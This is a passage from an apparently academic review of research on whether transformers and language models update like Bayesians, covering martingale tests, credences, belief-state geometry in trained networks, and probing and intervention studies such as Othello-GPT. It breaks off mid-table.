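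In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical about updating. They tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion weights. In the coin task, each model received 100 flips one at a time in a conversation and forecast the next flip after each stage. All the models' forecasts tended to move in the right direction, but those of the smaller models often stayed too close to one half, while those of the larger models often moved too far towards 0 or 1. Discounting old flips would not explain this overshooting, since it makes forecasts fluctuate around the coin's frequency without pushing them to the extremes. The smaller models could also give visibly different forecasts when the same flips arrived in a single prompt.

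These comparisons use a Bayesian with a uniform prior, so a gap doesn't by itself prove incoherence. Someone who was almost sure that coins are fair would stay near one half for a long time. Someone who thought every coin has a bias of 0.1 or 0.9 would correctly forecast 0.9 after 75 heads in 100 flips. The martingale test avoids this problem because it applies to a Bayesian with any prior.

Samanta and colleagues also point out that a forecast for the next flip gives only the mean of a posterior over the bias, not the posterior's width or shape. To find out how certain a model is, researchers have to examine how its forecasts respond to further flips, real or imputed.

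In another of their tasks, the models had to estimate the latent variable directly. Each model received descriptions of four types of film viewer, read 50 ratings by one viewer, and gave probabilities for the viewer's type and for the viewer's rating of another film. A Bayesian would calculate the second answer from the first, by averaging the four types' probabilities for each rating, weighted by how likely the viewer is to be each type. The models' two answers were only weakly connected. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average distance from the Bayesian answer about type fell from 61 for the smallest Llama model to 45 for the largest, while the distance for the rating rose from 28 to 53. Some gap was inevitable, because the Bayesian knew each type's full distribution of ratings and the models had only the averages. But that doesn't explain why the larger model did better on the type and worse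 on the rating.

Some models predicted ratings better when the prompt stated the type they had judged most likely. These models could use the information but had not fully done so on their own. The probability a model reports for a latent variable may therefore have little to do with how it makes its predictions.

The newest models in these studies date from 2024. Samanta and colleagues say researchers should extend their tests to the leading closed models. Many of these tests require a model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide, but the martingale test can work from generated text alone.

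### What order effects cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues defend the Bayesian description in the preprint *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025, revised 2026). They accept that models fail the exact test but deny that the failures matter much. They propose measuring violations by how much they increase log loss. If the data follow a Bayesian reference, a model's expected extra loss is the sum, over all its forecasts, of the KL divergence between the reference's forecast and the model's.

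They split this cost in two. A Bayesian reference gives the same forecast for every order of the same flips, but a language model may not. For any set of flips,

average over orders of KL(reference ‖ model's forecast for that order) = KL(reference ‖ model's averaged forecast) + J.

J measures how much worse the forecasts from one arbitrary order are than the forecasts averaged over all orders. It can't be negative, and it is zero if order makes no difference.

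Suppose the reference gives heads a probability of 0.7, while a model gives 0.8 for one order of the flips and 0.6 for the other. The model's extra loss is 0.041 bits with the first order and 0.031 with the second, or 0.036 on average. The average of the two forecasts is 0.7, which has no extra loss, so all of the model's extra loss comes from its forecast changing with the order of the flips.

Chlon and colleagues applied this to two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion weights. They compared the models with a Bayesian whose prior was a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½. To avoid infinite losses, they mixed 1% of an even split between heads and tails into each forecast.

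| Coin flips, in bits | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss after 256 flips, single order | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| Divergence after 256 flips, averaged over orders | 0.0022 | 0.0010 |
| Closer to the Bayesian than to the raw frequency after 4 flips, by | 0.134 | 0.147 |
| The same after 16 flips | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| The same after 256 flips | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Even the best forecast of a fair coin flip has an average loss of 1 bit, so an extra 0.020 bits is small. The first two rows use the KL divergence in opposite directions, but this makes little difference for values this small. Most of the extra loss therefore seems to come from order.

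The last three rows compare the averaged forecasts with a simple alternative, the share of heads so far. After four flips, the models were clearly closer to the Bayesian forecast than to this share. The share is a poor rule for short sequences because it gives a probability of zero to any result that hasn't yet appeared, and about half of the four-flip samples lacked either heads or tails. After 256 flips the two rules nearly coincide, so the low losses at that length are not evidence that the models are Bayesian rather than frequency counters. The models also showed no consistent difference from a rule that adds one to each count before dividing. This is the rule of Pólya's urn, and it is a Bayesian forecast that a network could also compute from two counts.

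Chlon and colleagues accept that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, do not in general make exactly exchangeable forecasts. They also say that order effects are not always harmless, and that their results do not show that a model contains a literal posterior distribution. They prove that a model whose forecasts often change greatly with the order of the evidence must have higher log loss as a result. In one set of question-answering tasks, averaging forecasts over different orders reduced loss about ten times as much for Qwen2.5-7B as for Llama-3.1-8B.

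Their reply does little to account for the earlier failures. Falck and colleagues shuffled the observed flips before generating each continuation, so the drift they found doesn't come from one particular order. The Qwen results are for predictions of the next flip after real data, where errors cannot accumulate through imputation.

Averaging over orders also doesn't guarantee exchangeability. It makes the forecast independent of the order of past results, but swapping the next two results may still change their joint probability, as it does for the forecaster who gives the midpoint between one half and the share of heads. In the same preprint, Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers on coin flips without *positional encoding*, the signal that marks each token's place in the text. Reordering the flips changed these networks' forecasts by no more than rounding error, whereas networks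 with any of four standard encodings showed a small but measurable effect. This traces the order effects to positional encoding, but, as with averaging, a network whose forecasts don't depend on the order of past flips may still fit no hidden parameter.

Log loss is also an insensitive test of whether a parameter exists. For a coin whose bias never changes, the discounted rule with γ = 0.99 has a long-run loss only about 0.004 bits per flip higher than that of a forecaster who knows the bias. This gap is smaller than the single-order figure for either Qwen model, yet if the rule imputes its own flips for long enough, it eventually produces only heads or only tails. The loss of 0.020 bits also looks larger when we treat the forecast as an estimate of the bias. Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts differed from the reference by about four percentage points on average, while the standard deviation of the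 reference's posterior after 256 flips of a fair coin is only about three percentage points.

Chlon and colleagues have a strong case if we need good forecasts of the next item, but a much weaker one if we want to know what the model has inferred about the coin.

### Whether the probabilities are credences

Even if a model passed every test of coherence, a probability of 0.7 that it assigned might still not be a credence. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) divide the problem into three questions: what researchers mean when they attribute confidence to a model, whether such confidence exists, and whether anyone can measure it.

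Their semantic claim is that researchers who say "the model is 75% confident" generally mean it literally. Researchers attribute confidence in statements about the world, such as who directed a film, so the phrase is not just shorthand for the probability of the next token. Many also say they want models to be honest about their own states, which suggests they want more than useful probabilities. They recognise that a model could produce accurate probabilities by imitating a well-informed person, and distinguishing this from honesty makes sense only if the model could have a confidence of its own to report.

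Keeling and Street's metaphysical claim is that models may have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. They take the *mentalist* view that a credence is a real state that helps to cause behaviour. On the rival *behaviourist* view, credences are a mathematical summary of an agent's choices. The best argument for real credences is that they would explain what models can do, such as finding their way through a simulated environment described in text. Keeling and Street compare this to the no-miracles argument for scientific realism. They think the conclusion is premature, because a model might do the task using statistical patterns in language.

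Probes that read the truth of a sentence from a model's activations give the argument some support. But a successful probe shows only that the activations contain information about truth. In principle, a probe could also succeed by detecting a desire whose strength happened to correlate with truth. Even if the detected state works like a belief, it may not come in degrees, which a credence must do.

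Their epistemic claim is that, even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may not work. One method is to ask the model how confident it is. The model's answer is randomly sampled, so it might have given a different figure. This alone isn't decisive, since a reading from a noisy thermometer is still evidence about the temperature. A more serious worry is that models learn to imitate human reports of confidence, whether or not they have any credences to report.

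Researchers can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. If 95 of 100 answers name David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*, they infer a credence of about 95%. But the proportion depends on settings the user chooses, such as *temperature*, which makes the model's choice of tokens more or less predictable. If a model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.7 at a temperature of 1, it gives that answer a probability of 0.84 at 0.5 and 0.60 at 2. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and sampling from all the tokens. That removes the distortion, but they still see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should match a credence.

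The remaining method uses the model's probabilities directly, without sampling. These probabilities are for tokens, whereas credences are about statements, so Keeling and Street try several rules for converting one to the other. The simplest treats the probability of "Yes" as the credence, but this leaves out tokens like "yes" and "absolutely", which express the same answer. Adding up the probabilities of all such tokens includes them, but the totals for yes and no still sum to less than 1, because some probability goes to irrelevant words. Dividing each total by their sum corrects this but ignores words like "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the statement. There is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Rewording the question can also change the probabilities, even though the statement stays the same.

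Forecasts of coin flips avoid some of these problems. If the prompt is a list of 0s and 1s, the claim that the next token will be 1 is close to the claim that the next flip will land heads. In the Qwen tests with 256 flips, the two possible results received more than 99.9% of the probability, so rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 changed almost nothing. But a single forecast gives at most a credence about the next flip, not a credence that the coin's bias lies in some range, such as 0.6 to 0.8.

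The martingale test matters more on the behaviourist view than on the mentalist one. A behaviourist who treats a model's forecasts as its choices can summarise them as beliefs about a bias only if they are coherent. If they are, she needs no facts about the inside of the network. A mentalist can accept that a model has incoherent credences, since people often have them too. She can also deny that a coherent model has credences, because a short program that follows the rule of Pólya's urn would pass every coherence test.

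### What the test implies about internal variables

When a model passes, its forecasts behave as if it were learning about a hidden parameter, at least in the respects the researchers checked. Passing does not show that the network has any particular internal variable, since it might only keep counts of heads and tails. Those counts would be a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that keeps all the information the flips contain about the bias, and researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it holds one. Passing also does not show whether the source of the data has a bias.

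A network can fail the martingale test even if it has an accurate variable for the coin's bias. Suppose it computes the correct posterior mean, but a later step adds 0.02 to the probability of heads. A probe on the earlier variable would find the correct estimate. But the network would generate slightly too many heads, and treating them as data would raise its estimate. After 50 real flips, 100 generated flips would raise the forecast by about two more percentage points on average, so the network would fail the test on a long enough continuation. The steady drift of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B could have a similar cause, or the models may never have had a good estimate of the bias.

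A failure counts against using the model's output as a guide to such a variable. The model's forecasts then have no posterior over the coin's bias, so the spread of its imputed futures can't be one. This barely affects the realist's position, since the researchers chose each coin's bias and the network may still track it. It is a bigger problem for an instrumentalist who treats the bias as a summary of the model's predictions, because that summary is then only approximately right and may become less accurate as the continuation grows.

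## What networks encode when the source of the data is known

A probe's result is easier to interpret when researchers know in advance what a good predictor has to remember. They can work this out if they generate the data themselves from a fully specified process. They train a network only to predict the next item in each sequence, then train a probe to read from its activations the quantity that an ideal predictor would keep from the items so far. The network's training data never include this quantity. If the probe works on new sequences but not on an untrained network, the trained network must have come to encode the quantity while learning to predict.

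### What prediction requires

Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, start from a condition called *predictive sufficiency*. A summary of a sequence meets it if someone who has only the summary makes the same forecast as someone who has the whole sequence:

P(next item | whole sequence) = P(next item | summary).

A network computes its forecast from its last vector of activations, so if it predicts perfectly, that vector must be a summary of the past data that is sufficient for the forecast. What the summary contains depends on the source. For exchangeable data, it is a sufficient statistic for the hidden parameter, such as the number of flips and the number of heads for a coin. If the source moves between hidden states, the posterior over its next state is enough. If the source is one of a fixed list of possibilities, the posterior over that list is enough.

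Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers on all three kinds of source. In the coin experiment, they drew each training coin's bias from a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 8, which averages 20% heads. They then tested the network on coins drawn with parameters 8 and 2, which averages 80% heads. A linear probe recovered the share of heads from the activations in both cases. Each sequence had 500 flips, enough for a Bayesian to overcome a misleading prior. After 400 heads, someone still using the training prior would forecast heads with probability (2 + 400)/(10 + 500), or 0.79. The variable therefore remained accurate outside the training conditions, as a realist would expect, although a plain count of heads would have too.

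Another experiment used bell curves whose mean and precision (1 divided by the variance) were both unknown. For each sequence, Zhang and colleagues drew a precision from a gamma distribution, which covers the positive numbers, with an average of 5. They drew a mean from a bell curve centred on 1 with that precision, and then drew 500 numbers from a bell curve with that mean and precision. For the test on shifted data, they moved the centre to 5 and lowered the average precision to 2. A linear probe again recovered both the mean and the precision. It was less accurate for finer details of the posterior, where a probe with an extra layer did better. But a more powerful probe can do some of the calculation itself, so its success is weaker evidence about what the network encodes.

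Zhang and colleagues regard the result for precision as the more informative one. The network's best strategy was to forecast the average of the numbers so far, which doesn't depend on how spread out they are. If training nevertheless led the network to encode the spread, the network encoded more about the source than its forecasts required. However, the spread can also be estimated from an average of the squared inputs, and even an untrained transformer might compute something similar, so the result would be more convincing if it were compared with the same probe on an untrained network.

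A network with 128 activations could also store ten numbers individually, and a probe could then compute their mean from them. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues tried to recover each number separately from the activations after the tenth. The probe recovered the tenth number perfectly but gave only noisy estimates of the other nine. Some correlation between the estimates and the true numbers was inevitable, because each number carries information about the mean they all share. The mean and standard deviation of the ten numbers were much easier to recover than the numbers themselves, so the network had apparently summarised the sequence instead of memorising it.

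For a source with four hidden states and 64 possible tokens, a probe identified the most probable next state about 91% of the time. A probe on the same activations identified the next state on the most likely path through the whole sequence only 60% of the time. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because that path also depends on tokens the network had not yet received. With one more token, the second figure rose to 81%.

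The third kind of source was a rectangle, chosen from 784 possible rectangles on a grid. The network received random points from inside it. A Bayesian would rule out every rectangle that excludes any of the points and favour the smaller ones among the rest, because doubling a rectangle's area makes 20 particular points about a million times less probable. On an evenly spaced grid, the probe identified the right rectangle 87% of the time after 20 points and 99.5% of the time after 50. On an uneven grid, which had some very narrow columns and rows, the figures were 66% and 88.5%.

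Although this probe returned 784 probabilities, the network did not have to store a posterior over rectangles. The posterior depends only on the number of points and their minimum and maximum horizontal and vertical coordinates. A probe this simple could identify the right rectangle from those four coordinates alone. Similarly, the coin network may store only the counts of heads and flips rather than a posterior.

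### Topics in text

Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, looked for a latent variable in models of ordinary text. Word order matters in a sentence but much less to what a document is about, so they treated topics as roughly exchangeable. They used a standard topic model, *latent Dirichlet allocation*, in which each topic is a distribution over words and each document has its own mixture of topics. The topic model generates each word by picking a topic from the document's mixture and then a word from that topic. The mixture is the latent variable, corresponding to the coin's bias.

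They began with artificial 100-word documents generated from five topics. In the easiest setting, a probe on a small transformer identified a document's main topic 83% of the time, compared with 87% for a topic model fitted to the same data. But a much simpler system, which gave each word its own vector and learned the topics directly, scored 86%. Most of the information was therefore available from individual words, and the probe might have learned the topics itself instead of reading them from the transformer. To check this, they trained five transformers, each on documents from a different topic model, and tested probes on every pairing of transformer and topic model. The probes did well only on documents from the topic model that had generated the transformer's training data, so the transformer's training did matter.

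The true topics of real text are unknown, so a fitted topic model's estimates served as the target. On Wikipedia articles with 20 topics, a probe on GPT-2-large agreed with the topic model about the main topic 88.5% of the time, compared with 58% for a probe on an untrained GPT-2. Training clearly helped, but the result shows only that the language model and the topic model respond to similar regularities in the text. It cannot show that a topic such as "sport" or "weather" is a hidden cause of the words.

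### Beliefs about a machine's hidden state

The order of the symbols matters if the source changes as it runs. A *hidden Markov model* is a machine with a fixed list of states. At each step it moves to a new state or stays put, with probabilities that depend only on its current state, and emits a symbol. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. Her belief state is her posterior over the current state.

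In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used a machine called Mess3, which has three states and emits the symbols A, B and C. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the symbol that matches its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075.

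An observer who knows all this but has received no symbols gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is A, her belief state becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Suppose the next symbol is B. She first allows for the machine's move, which gives the first state a probability of 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.7725 and each of the others 0.11375. She then multiplies each of these by the probability that the state would produce a B:

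0.7725 × 0.075 = 0.0579, 0.11375 × 0.85 = 0.0967, 0.11375 × 0.075 = 0.0085.

Dividing by their sum gives a belief state of about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). If the B had come before the A, the first two probabilities would be the other way round, so these beliefs are not exchangeable. In general, if η is the row of probabilities before symbol x, the new row is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of moving from one state to another while emitting x. Multiplying the new row by **1**, a column of ones, adds up its entries, and dividing by that total makes the row sum to 1.

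Each belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner of the triangle represents certainty about one state. Each letter has its own updating rule, which maps the whole triangle onto a smaller triangle towards one corner. After one letter, the belief state therefore lies in one of three smaller triangles, after two letters in one of nine, and so on. Plotting the belief states for all long sequences produces a *fractal*, a pattern that contains ever smaller and somewhat distorted copies of itself.

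Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of ten letters from Mess3. They then used linear regression to predict the observer's belief state after each sequence from the network's last vector of activations, which has 64 entries. The predictions had a mean squared error of about 0.0004 and formed the fractal when plotted. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the sequences and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce fractals from arbitrary activations.

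But the Mess3 result has a simpler explanation. On this machine, the probability that the next letter is A is always 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of the first state. The same formula links B to the second state and C to the third. A network that encoded only its three forecast probabilities would therefore contain the whole fractal.

A second machine, called RRXOR, makes it possible to distinguish the two explanations. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 0 if the first two match and 1 if they differ, and then repeats the process. Suppose one observer knows that a new round is about to begin, and another knows that the first bit of the round was 0. Both give the next bit an even chance of being 1, but the second observer also knows that the next two bits will match, while the first considers all four pairs equally likely. RRXOR has 36 belief states, many of which imply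 the same forecast for the next bit. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between belief states in the network's activations closely matched the true distances (R² = 0.95, where 1 would be perfect). Differences in the next-bit forecast accounted for the distances much less well (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained the full pattern, so they had to combine the activations of all the layers to recover it.

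Keeping such distinctions can help a predictor, because belief states that give the same probabilities for the next bit can give different probabilities for a later one. A recurrent network passes a fixed set of numbers from one step to the next, so it must keep these distinctions to predict as well as possible. Shai and colleagues say the implication is less obvious for transformers, which can go back to the earlier symbols at every step. The theory also doesn't require the belief state to appear in a form that a linear probe can read. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without a linear copy of the belief states. The evidence that trained transformers do contain such a copy is experimental.

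### Quantum and post-quantum belief states

Some sources have no finite list of hidden states for an observer to have beliefs about. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on data from two such sources as well as Mess3. The first, the *Bloch Walk*, emits four symbols. A single *qubit*, the smallest unit of quantum memory, is enough to generate it, but a hidden Markov model would need infinitely many states. The second, the *Moon process*, emits three symbols, and neither a finite hidden Markov model nor a finite quantum system can generate it. The paper calls it "post-quantum" because it can be described exactly, with three numbers, in a more general theory that physicists devised to study what might lie beyond quantum mechanics.

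It may seem strange that a network on an ordinary computer could hold the belief state of a qubit. But for the Bloch Walk this belief state consists of just two numbers, u and v. They give the location of a point in a disc, which is a slice through the ball that physicists use to picture a qubit. With the settings in the experiment, the forecasts are

P(0) = 0.25 + 0.069v, P(1) = 0.25 − 0.069v,
P(2) = 0.25 + 0.069u, P(3) = 0.25 − 0.069u.

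Before any symbols arrive, u and v are both 0 and the four symbols are equally likely. A 0 raises v to 0.275, which makes another 0 slightly more likely. If a 2 comes next, u becomes 0.275 and v falls to −0.264, so a 1 is now more likely than a 0. Each update takes a few multiplications and a division.

The theorem about infinitely many states concerns a different way of storing information from the one a network can use. A hidden Markov model is in one of a set of mutually exclusive states, and a belief state is a mixture of them. The possible mixtures form a shape with a finite number of corners, such as the triangle for Mess3, and each corner represents certainty about one state. A disc has no corners, and every point on its edge counts as a separate state of certainty. A network can store the two coordinates of a point in the disc directly, to the precision of the computer's arithmetic.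 Networks are still no substitute for quantum computers, because the number of coordinates can quadruple with each added qubit. Riechers and colleagues calculate that a network imitating the 4,000 or so qubits needed to break modern encryption would need more neurons than the observable universe has atoms.

They trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network on sequences of eight symbols. For each network they looked for an *affine map*, a set of weighted sums plus constants, from the activations of all the layers to the correct belief state. The same map had to work for every sequence, and the Bloch Walk has more than 87,000 sequences of up to eight symbols. As an alternative target, they used a hidden Markov model that approximates the source by remembering only the last three symbols. For the Bloch Walk this model has 64 states, and one layer has 64 activations, so the network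 had enough activations to represent it. They also repeated the procedure on untrained networks.

The table shows how well the mapping preserved the angles between pairs of belief states in the transformers and in LSTMs, one of the recurrent types.

| | Mess3 | Bloch Walk | Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest exact description | three classical states | one qubit | three-number post-quantum model |
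| R² for the smallest exact description | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| R² for the three-symbol approximation | 0.50–0.88 | 0.42–0.56 | 0.36 |

In every kind of network, the map's error was lower for the smallest exact description than for the approximation or for the untrained network. On the Bloch Walk, the error for the exact description fell by more than 80% in the first 20 to 40 rounds of training, while the fit to the approximation stayed poor throughout. Riechers and colleagues conclude that networks of very different designs learn the same geometry, and that it matches the quantum description better than a classical one.

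The agreement between designs is impressive, but the comparison doesn't directly support the conclusion about quantum descriptions. The three-symbol approximation also fitted badly for Mess3, which is a classical source. The poor fit shows that the networks keep information about more than the last three symbols, and a better classical approximation might have come closer. In the formulas for the Bloch Walk, u and v are just rescaled differences between forecast probabilities, so, as with Mess3, a network that encoded only its forecast for the next symbol would contain the whole pattern.

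A fourth process, FRDN, is more informative on this point. A three-level quantum system can generate it, but no finite hidden Markov model can. It has only two symbols, so a forecast of the next one takes a single number, while the belief state takes three. All four kinds of network again encoded the belief state better than the approximation, so in both the quantum and classical cases the networks encode more than the next forecast.

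### What the belief states are about

The network's activations encode a belief state, which is the probability of each state of the Mess3 machine given the symbols received, rather than the one state the machine is actually in. After AB, the belief state gives the third state a probability of only 5%, but the machine may still be in it. Two observers who had received different parts of the same sequence would have different belief states, even if neither had made a mistake.

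An instrumentalist can argue that the belief state describes the predictions, not the machine that generates the data. Riechers and colleagues treat each belief state as a probability distribution over possible future sequences. A belief state halfway between two others gives every future sequence a probability halfway between theirs, so each point in the fractal represents a possible forecast. They also warn that a "belief state" in their general sense need not be a distribution over latent variables.

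A realist can answer that a belief about the machine is still about the machine and can be accurate or inaccurate. Across many runs that begin with A, the machine is in its first state 85% of the time after that symbol. The researchers could verify this from the record of the machine's states, which the network never received. This reply works well for Mess3 because somebody built it with three states.

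However, the data alone don't determine those states. A second machine could have a first state equivalent to a 99% chance of Mess3's first state and a 0.5% chance of each of the others, with its other two states defined in the same way. With suitable transition probabilities, it would give every sequence of letters exactly the same probability as Mess3. After an initial A, an observer of this machine would give its first state a probability of about 0.86, compared with 0.85 for Mess3's first state. A linear formula converts one belief state into the other, so a linear probe can read both equally well. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process. The process does determine the smallest set of belief states, up to a linear change of coordinates, much as in the identifiability theorems for networks that make the same predictions.

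A structural realist would say this is what the network has got right. A linear change of coordinates moves the corners of the triangle but preserves which belief states lie on a straight line, which lies halfway between two others, and how each symbol changes them. A more traditional realist can add that one of the machines produced the data, even if the network cannot distinguish them. That is true, but then a successful probe for the 85% is no evidence for Mess3 over the second machine. The researchers know which machine produced the data only because they built the source.

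The Bloch Walk raises a harder problem. Its smallest exact description refers to a qubit, but the training data came from a program on an ordinary computer, which has no qubits. The description fits perfectly, and four kinds of network arrive at it. Anyone who used it to infer what the source is physically made of would still be wrong, because the simplest way to predict a process need not resemble the mechanism that produces it.

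The realist may have a good reply here too. A program can generate the Bloch Walk by storing u and v, drawing a symbol with the probabilities they imply, and then updating them. If the source is such a program, the network has recovered two numbers that the source stores. These numbers depend entirely on the symbols so far, as the contents of Pólya's urn depend on the draws, so an observer who has received every symbol knows them exactly. But a real qubit could produce the same distribution of symbols, and so could a machine with an infinite list of classical states. The same internal variable would then be an exact record of one source and an uncertain belief about another. The network's activations could be identical in each case, so they can't be used to tell which kind of source produced the symbols.

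### The comparison with the Bayesian brain

Riechers and colleagues write that networks represent their beliefs "as if performing iterative Bayesian updates". People also often perform as if their brains were doing Bayesian calculations, and neuroscientists and philosophers have argued for years about what this "as if" implies. Colombo and Seriès, in *Bayes in the Brain* (2012), drew only an instrumentalist conclusion from the evidence of people's performance.

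The psychologists Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to use sight, touch or both to judge which of two ridges was taller. A Bayesian with a flat prior would average the two senses' estimates, giving more weight to the less variable one. If the variance of judgements is 1 by sight and 4 by touch, sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2, and the variance of the combined judgement falls to 0.8. Ernst and Banks measured each person's variance with one sense at a time and used it to predict the variance with both. The predictions were very close to the results.

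Colombo and Seriès deny that this shows that the brain does Bayesian inference. Experiments of this kind compare people's answers with those of an ideal observer but don't show how people arrive at them. A brain that had learned a look-up table, with a stored answer for each combination of signals, could perform just as well. Researchers had also usually chosen the prior and the penalty for errors to make the mathematics easy. Colombo and Seriès mention the no-miracles argument but consider a realist conclusion premature. They would accept one if Bayesian models also made successful predictions about the underlying neural mechanisms.

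The evidence from networks is better in two ways. The researchers fixed the source, which determines the correct prior, so they didn't have to choose one for convenience. They also found the predicted quantities inside the network, whereas Ernst and Banks had only people's judgements. For RRXOR and FRDN, the network's activations contained distinctions that the next forecast doesn't reveal. Bayesian theory predicted this pattern before anyone looked for it, so the result meets part of the standard that Colombo and Seriès set.

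A look-up table could still explain the results of some of the experiments. Under the standard settings, Riechers and colleagues trained each network on about 500 million sequences of eight symbols, but the Bloch Walk has only 65,536 different ones. A network could in principle have learned a separate response to each sequence instead of a general method of updating. Holding back some sequences when fitting the probe doesn't rule this out, because the network had already been trained on them. A table of next-symbol forecasts would reproduce the geometry for Mess3 and the Bloch Walk, although not for RRXOR or FRDN. The bell-curve experiment by Zhang and colleagues is stronger evidence against a look-up table, because no table could list every sequence of 500 real numbers and their probe still worked after they shifted the distribution.

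Even with a general method, a network such as a transformer might calculate each belief state afresh from the symbols so far instead of updating the previous one. Bayes's rule would then correctly describe the results but not the steps. Shai and colleagues say that their findings suggest some form of Bayesian updating, but that they did not test for it directly.

Williams and Drayson argue that the philosophical debate about Bayesian brains has confused two distinctions. The first is between models that describe only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs and models that describe the mechanism in between. The second is between realism and instrumentalism, and a person can take either position on either kind of model. The same applies to networks. Someone could hold that a network trained on Mess3 really has beliefs about the machine's state without having a view on how it calculates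 them, and another person could describe every step of the calculation but regard "belief" as a convenient name for a point in a triangle.

A realist account of the mechanism needs to connect the Bayesian description to the parts that carry it out. Das, Ray and Bhattacharya (2026) apply this standard to the brain in *Recursive Gaussian Processes and the Bayesian Brain* and think that research on the wiring of the cortex supplies the right kind of evidence. In an artificial network, researchers can record every activation and weight, and they can change the supposed belief state to test whether the forecasts change as Bayes's rule requires.

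## Whether networks use the variables that can be read from them

A probe can read a quantity from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it. The coin network's activations depend on every flip, so they may encode whether the first one landed heads, and a probe could learn to read this. But if the network's forecasts are exchangeable, they depend only on the counts of heads and tails, not on which flip came first.

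The information a probe reads may not even come from training. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that a linear probe can already read many properties of the input from networks with random weights. They also describe work by Wes Gurnee and colleagues on single neurons that respond to French text. Disabling one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million weights, but by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. So a neuron can detect French reliably and still matter little to a large model's predictions. Joshi and colleagues mention that a linear probe can likewise be accurate even when pushing the activations along its direction doesn't reliably change what the model does.

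### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues survey research on *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They distinguish six kinds of claim about a feature. The table applies these claims to the direction in the coin network whose value is 0.7.

| Claim | Meaning for the coin network | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The activations carry some information about the bias | Some probe does better than a guess made without the activations |
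| Accessibility | A probe of a stated kind, such as a linear one, can recover the estimate | The probe reaches a stated accuracy |
| Identification | The direction is the right one, apart from its sign and scale | A method recovers the direction itself, not only its value |
| Functional substitution | A reconstruction of the activations can replace them | The forecasts stay the same after the replacement |
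| Causal deployment | The network uses the estimate to make its forecast | Changing the estimate changes the forecast by the claimed route |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | An account of how the network uses the estimate is correct | The account predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to |

A successful probe supports only the claims of representation and accessibility. The other claims don't all follow from one another. For example, a replacement may preserve a network's output but compute it differently, which would be functional substitution without mechanistic faithfulness.

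A failed probe can also mislead researchers. Suppose a layer stores two properties in one number, f₁ − f₂, where each f is 1 if the property is present and 0 if not. Each property is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the other. A probe that reads a positive number as the first property and a negative number as the second is wrong only when both are present. It explains about 95% of the variance in each property, but the best linear probe explains only 50%. Researchers who tried only linear probes might conclude that the network had lost half the information.

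### Changing the board in a game of Othello

The best-known evidence that networks use the variables that can be read from them comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter squares far from the new disc.

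Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, such as A4 or H6, and never received the board or the rules. On new games, its most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To check that it had not simply memorised games, they trained another network only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

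Linear probes trained to read whether each square was empty, black or white were wrong about at least 20% of squares in every layer of the network. Nonlinear probes, which had an extra layer, were wrong about only 1.7% in the network's best layer. On an untrained network, nonlinear probes were wrong about roughly 26%, so their low error depended on the network's training.

To find out whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues changed the activations in the middle of a game. For example, they chose a square with a white disc and adjusted the activations for the latest move, in small steps, until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated this in each later layer, because those layers also use activations from before the change. If the altered board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's N most probable moves. They counted each illegal move among the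 network's N, and each legal move missing from them, as an error.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to edit the same network's representation of the board. They trained linear probes to read whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6% in the best layer. The players alternate, so the player about to move is black on one turn and white on the next. To work out a disc's colour, a probe has to combine its owner with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do because it only computes a weighted sum. The rules treat the two colours alike, so the network needs to represent only which player owns each disc. Nanda and colleagues could then change a disc's represented owner by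 adding a single vector to the activations in each layer.

| Intervention | Errors per position without it | Errors per position with it |
|---|---|---|
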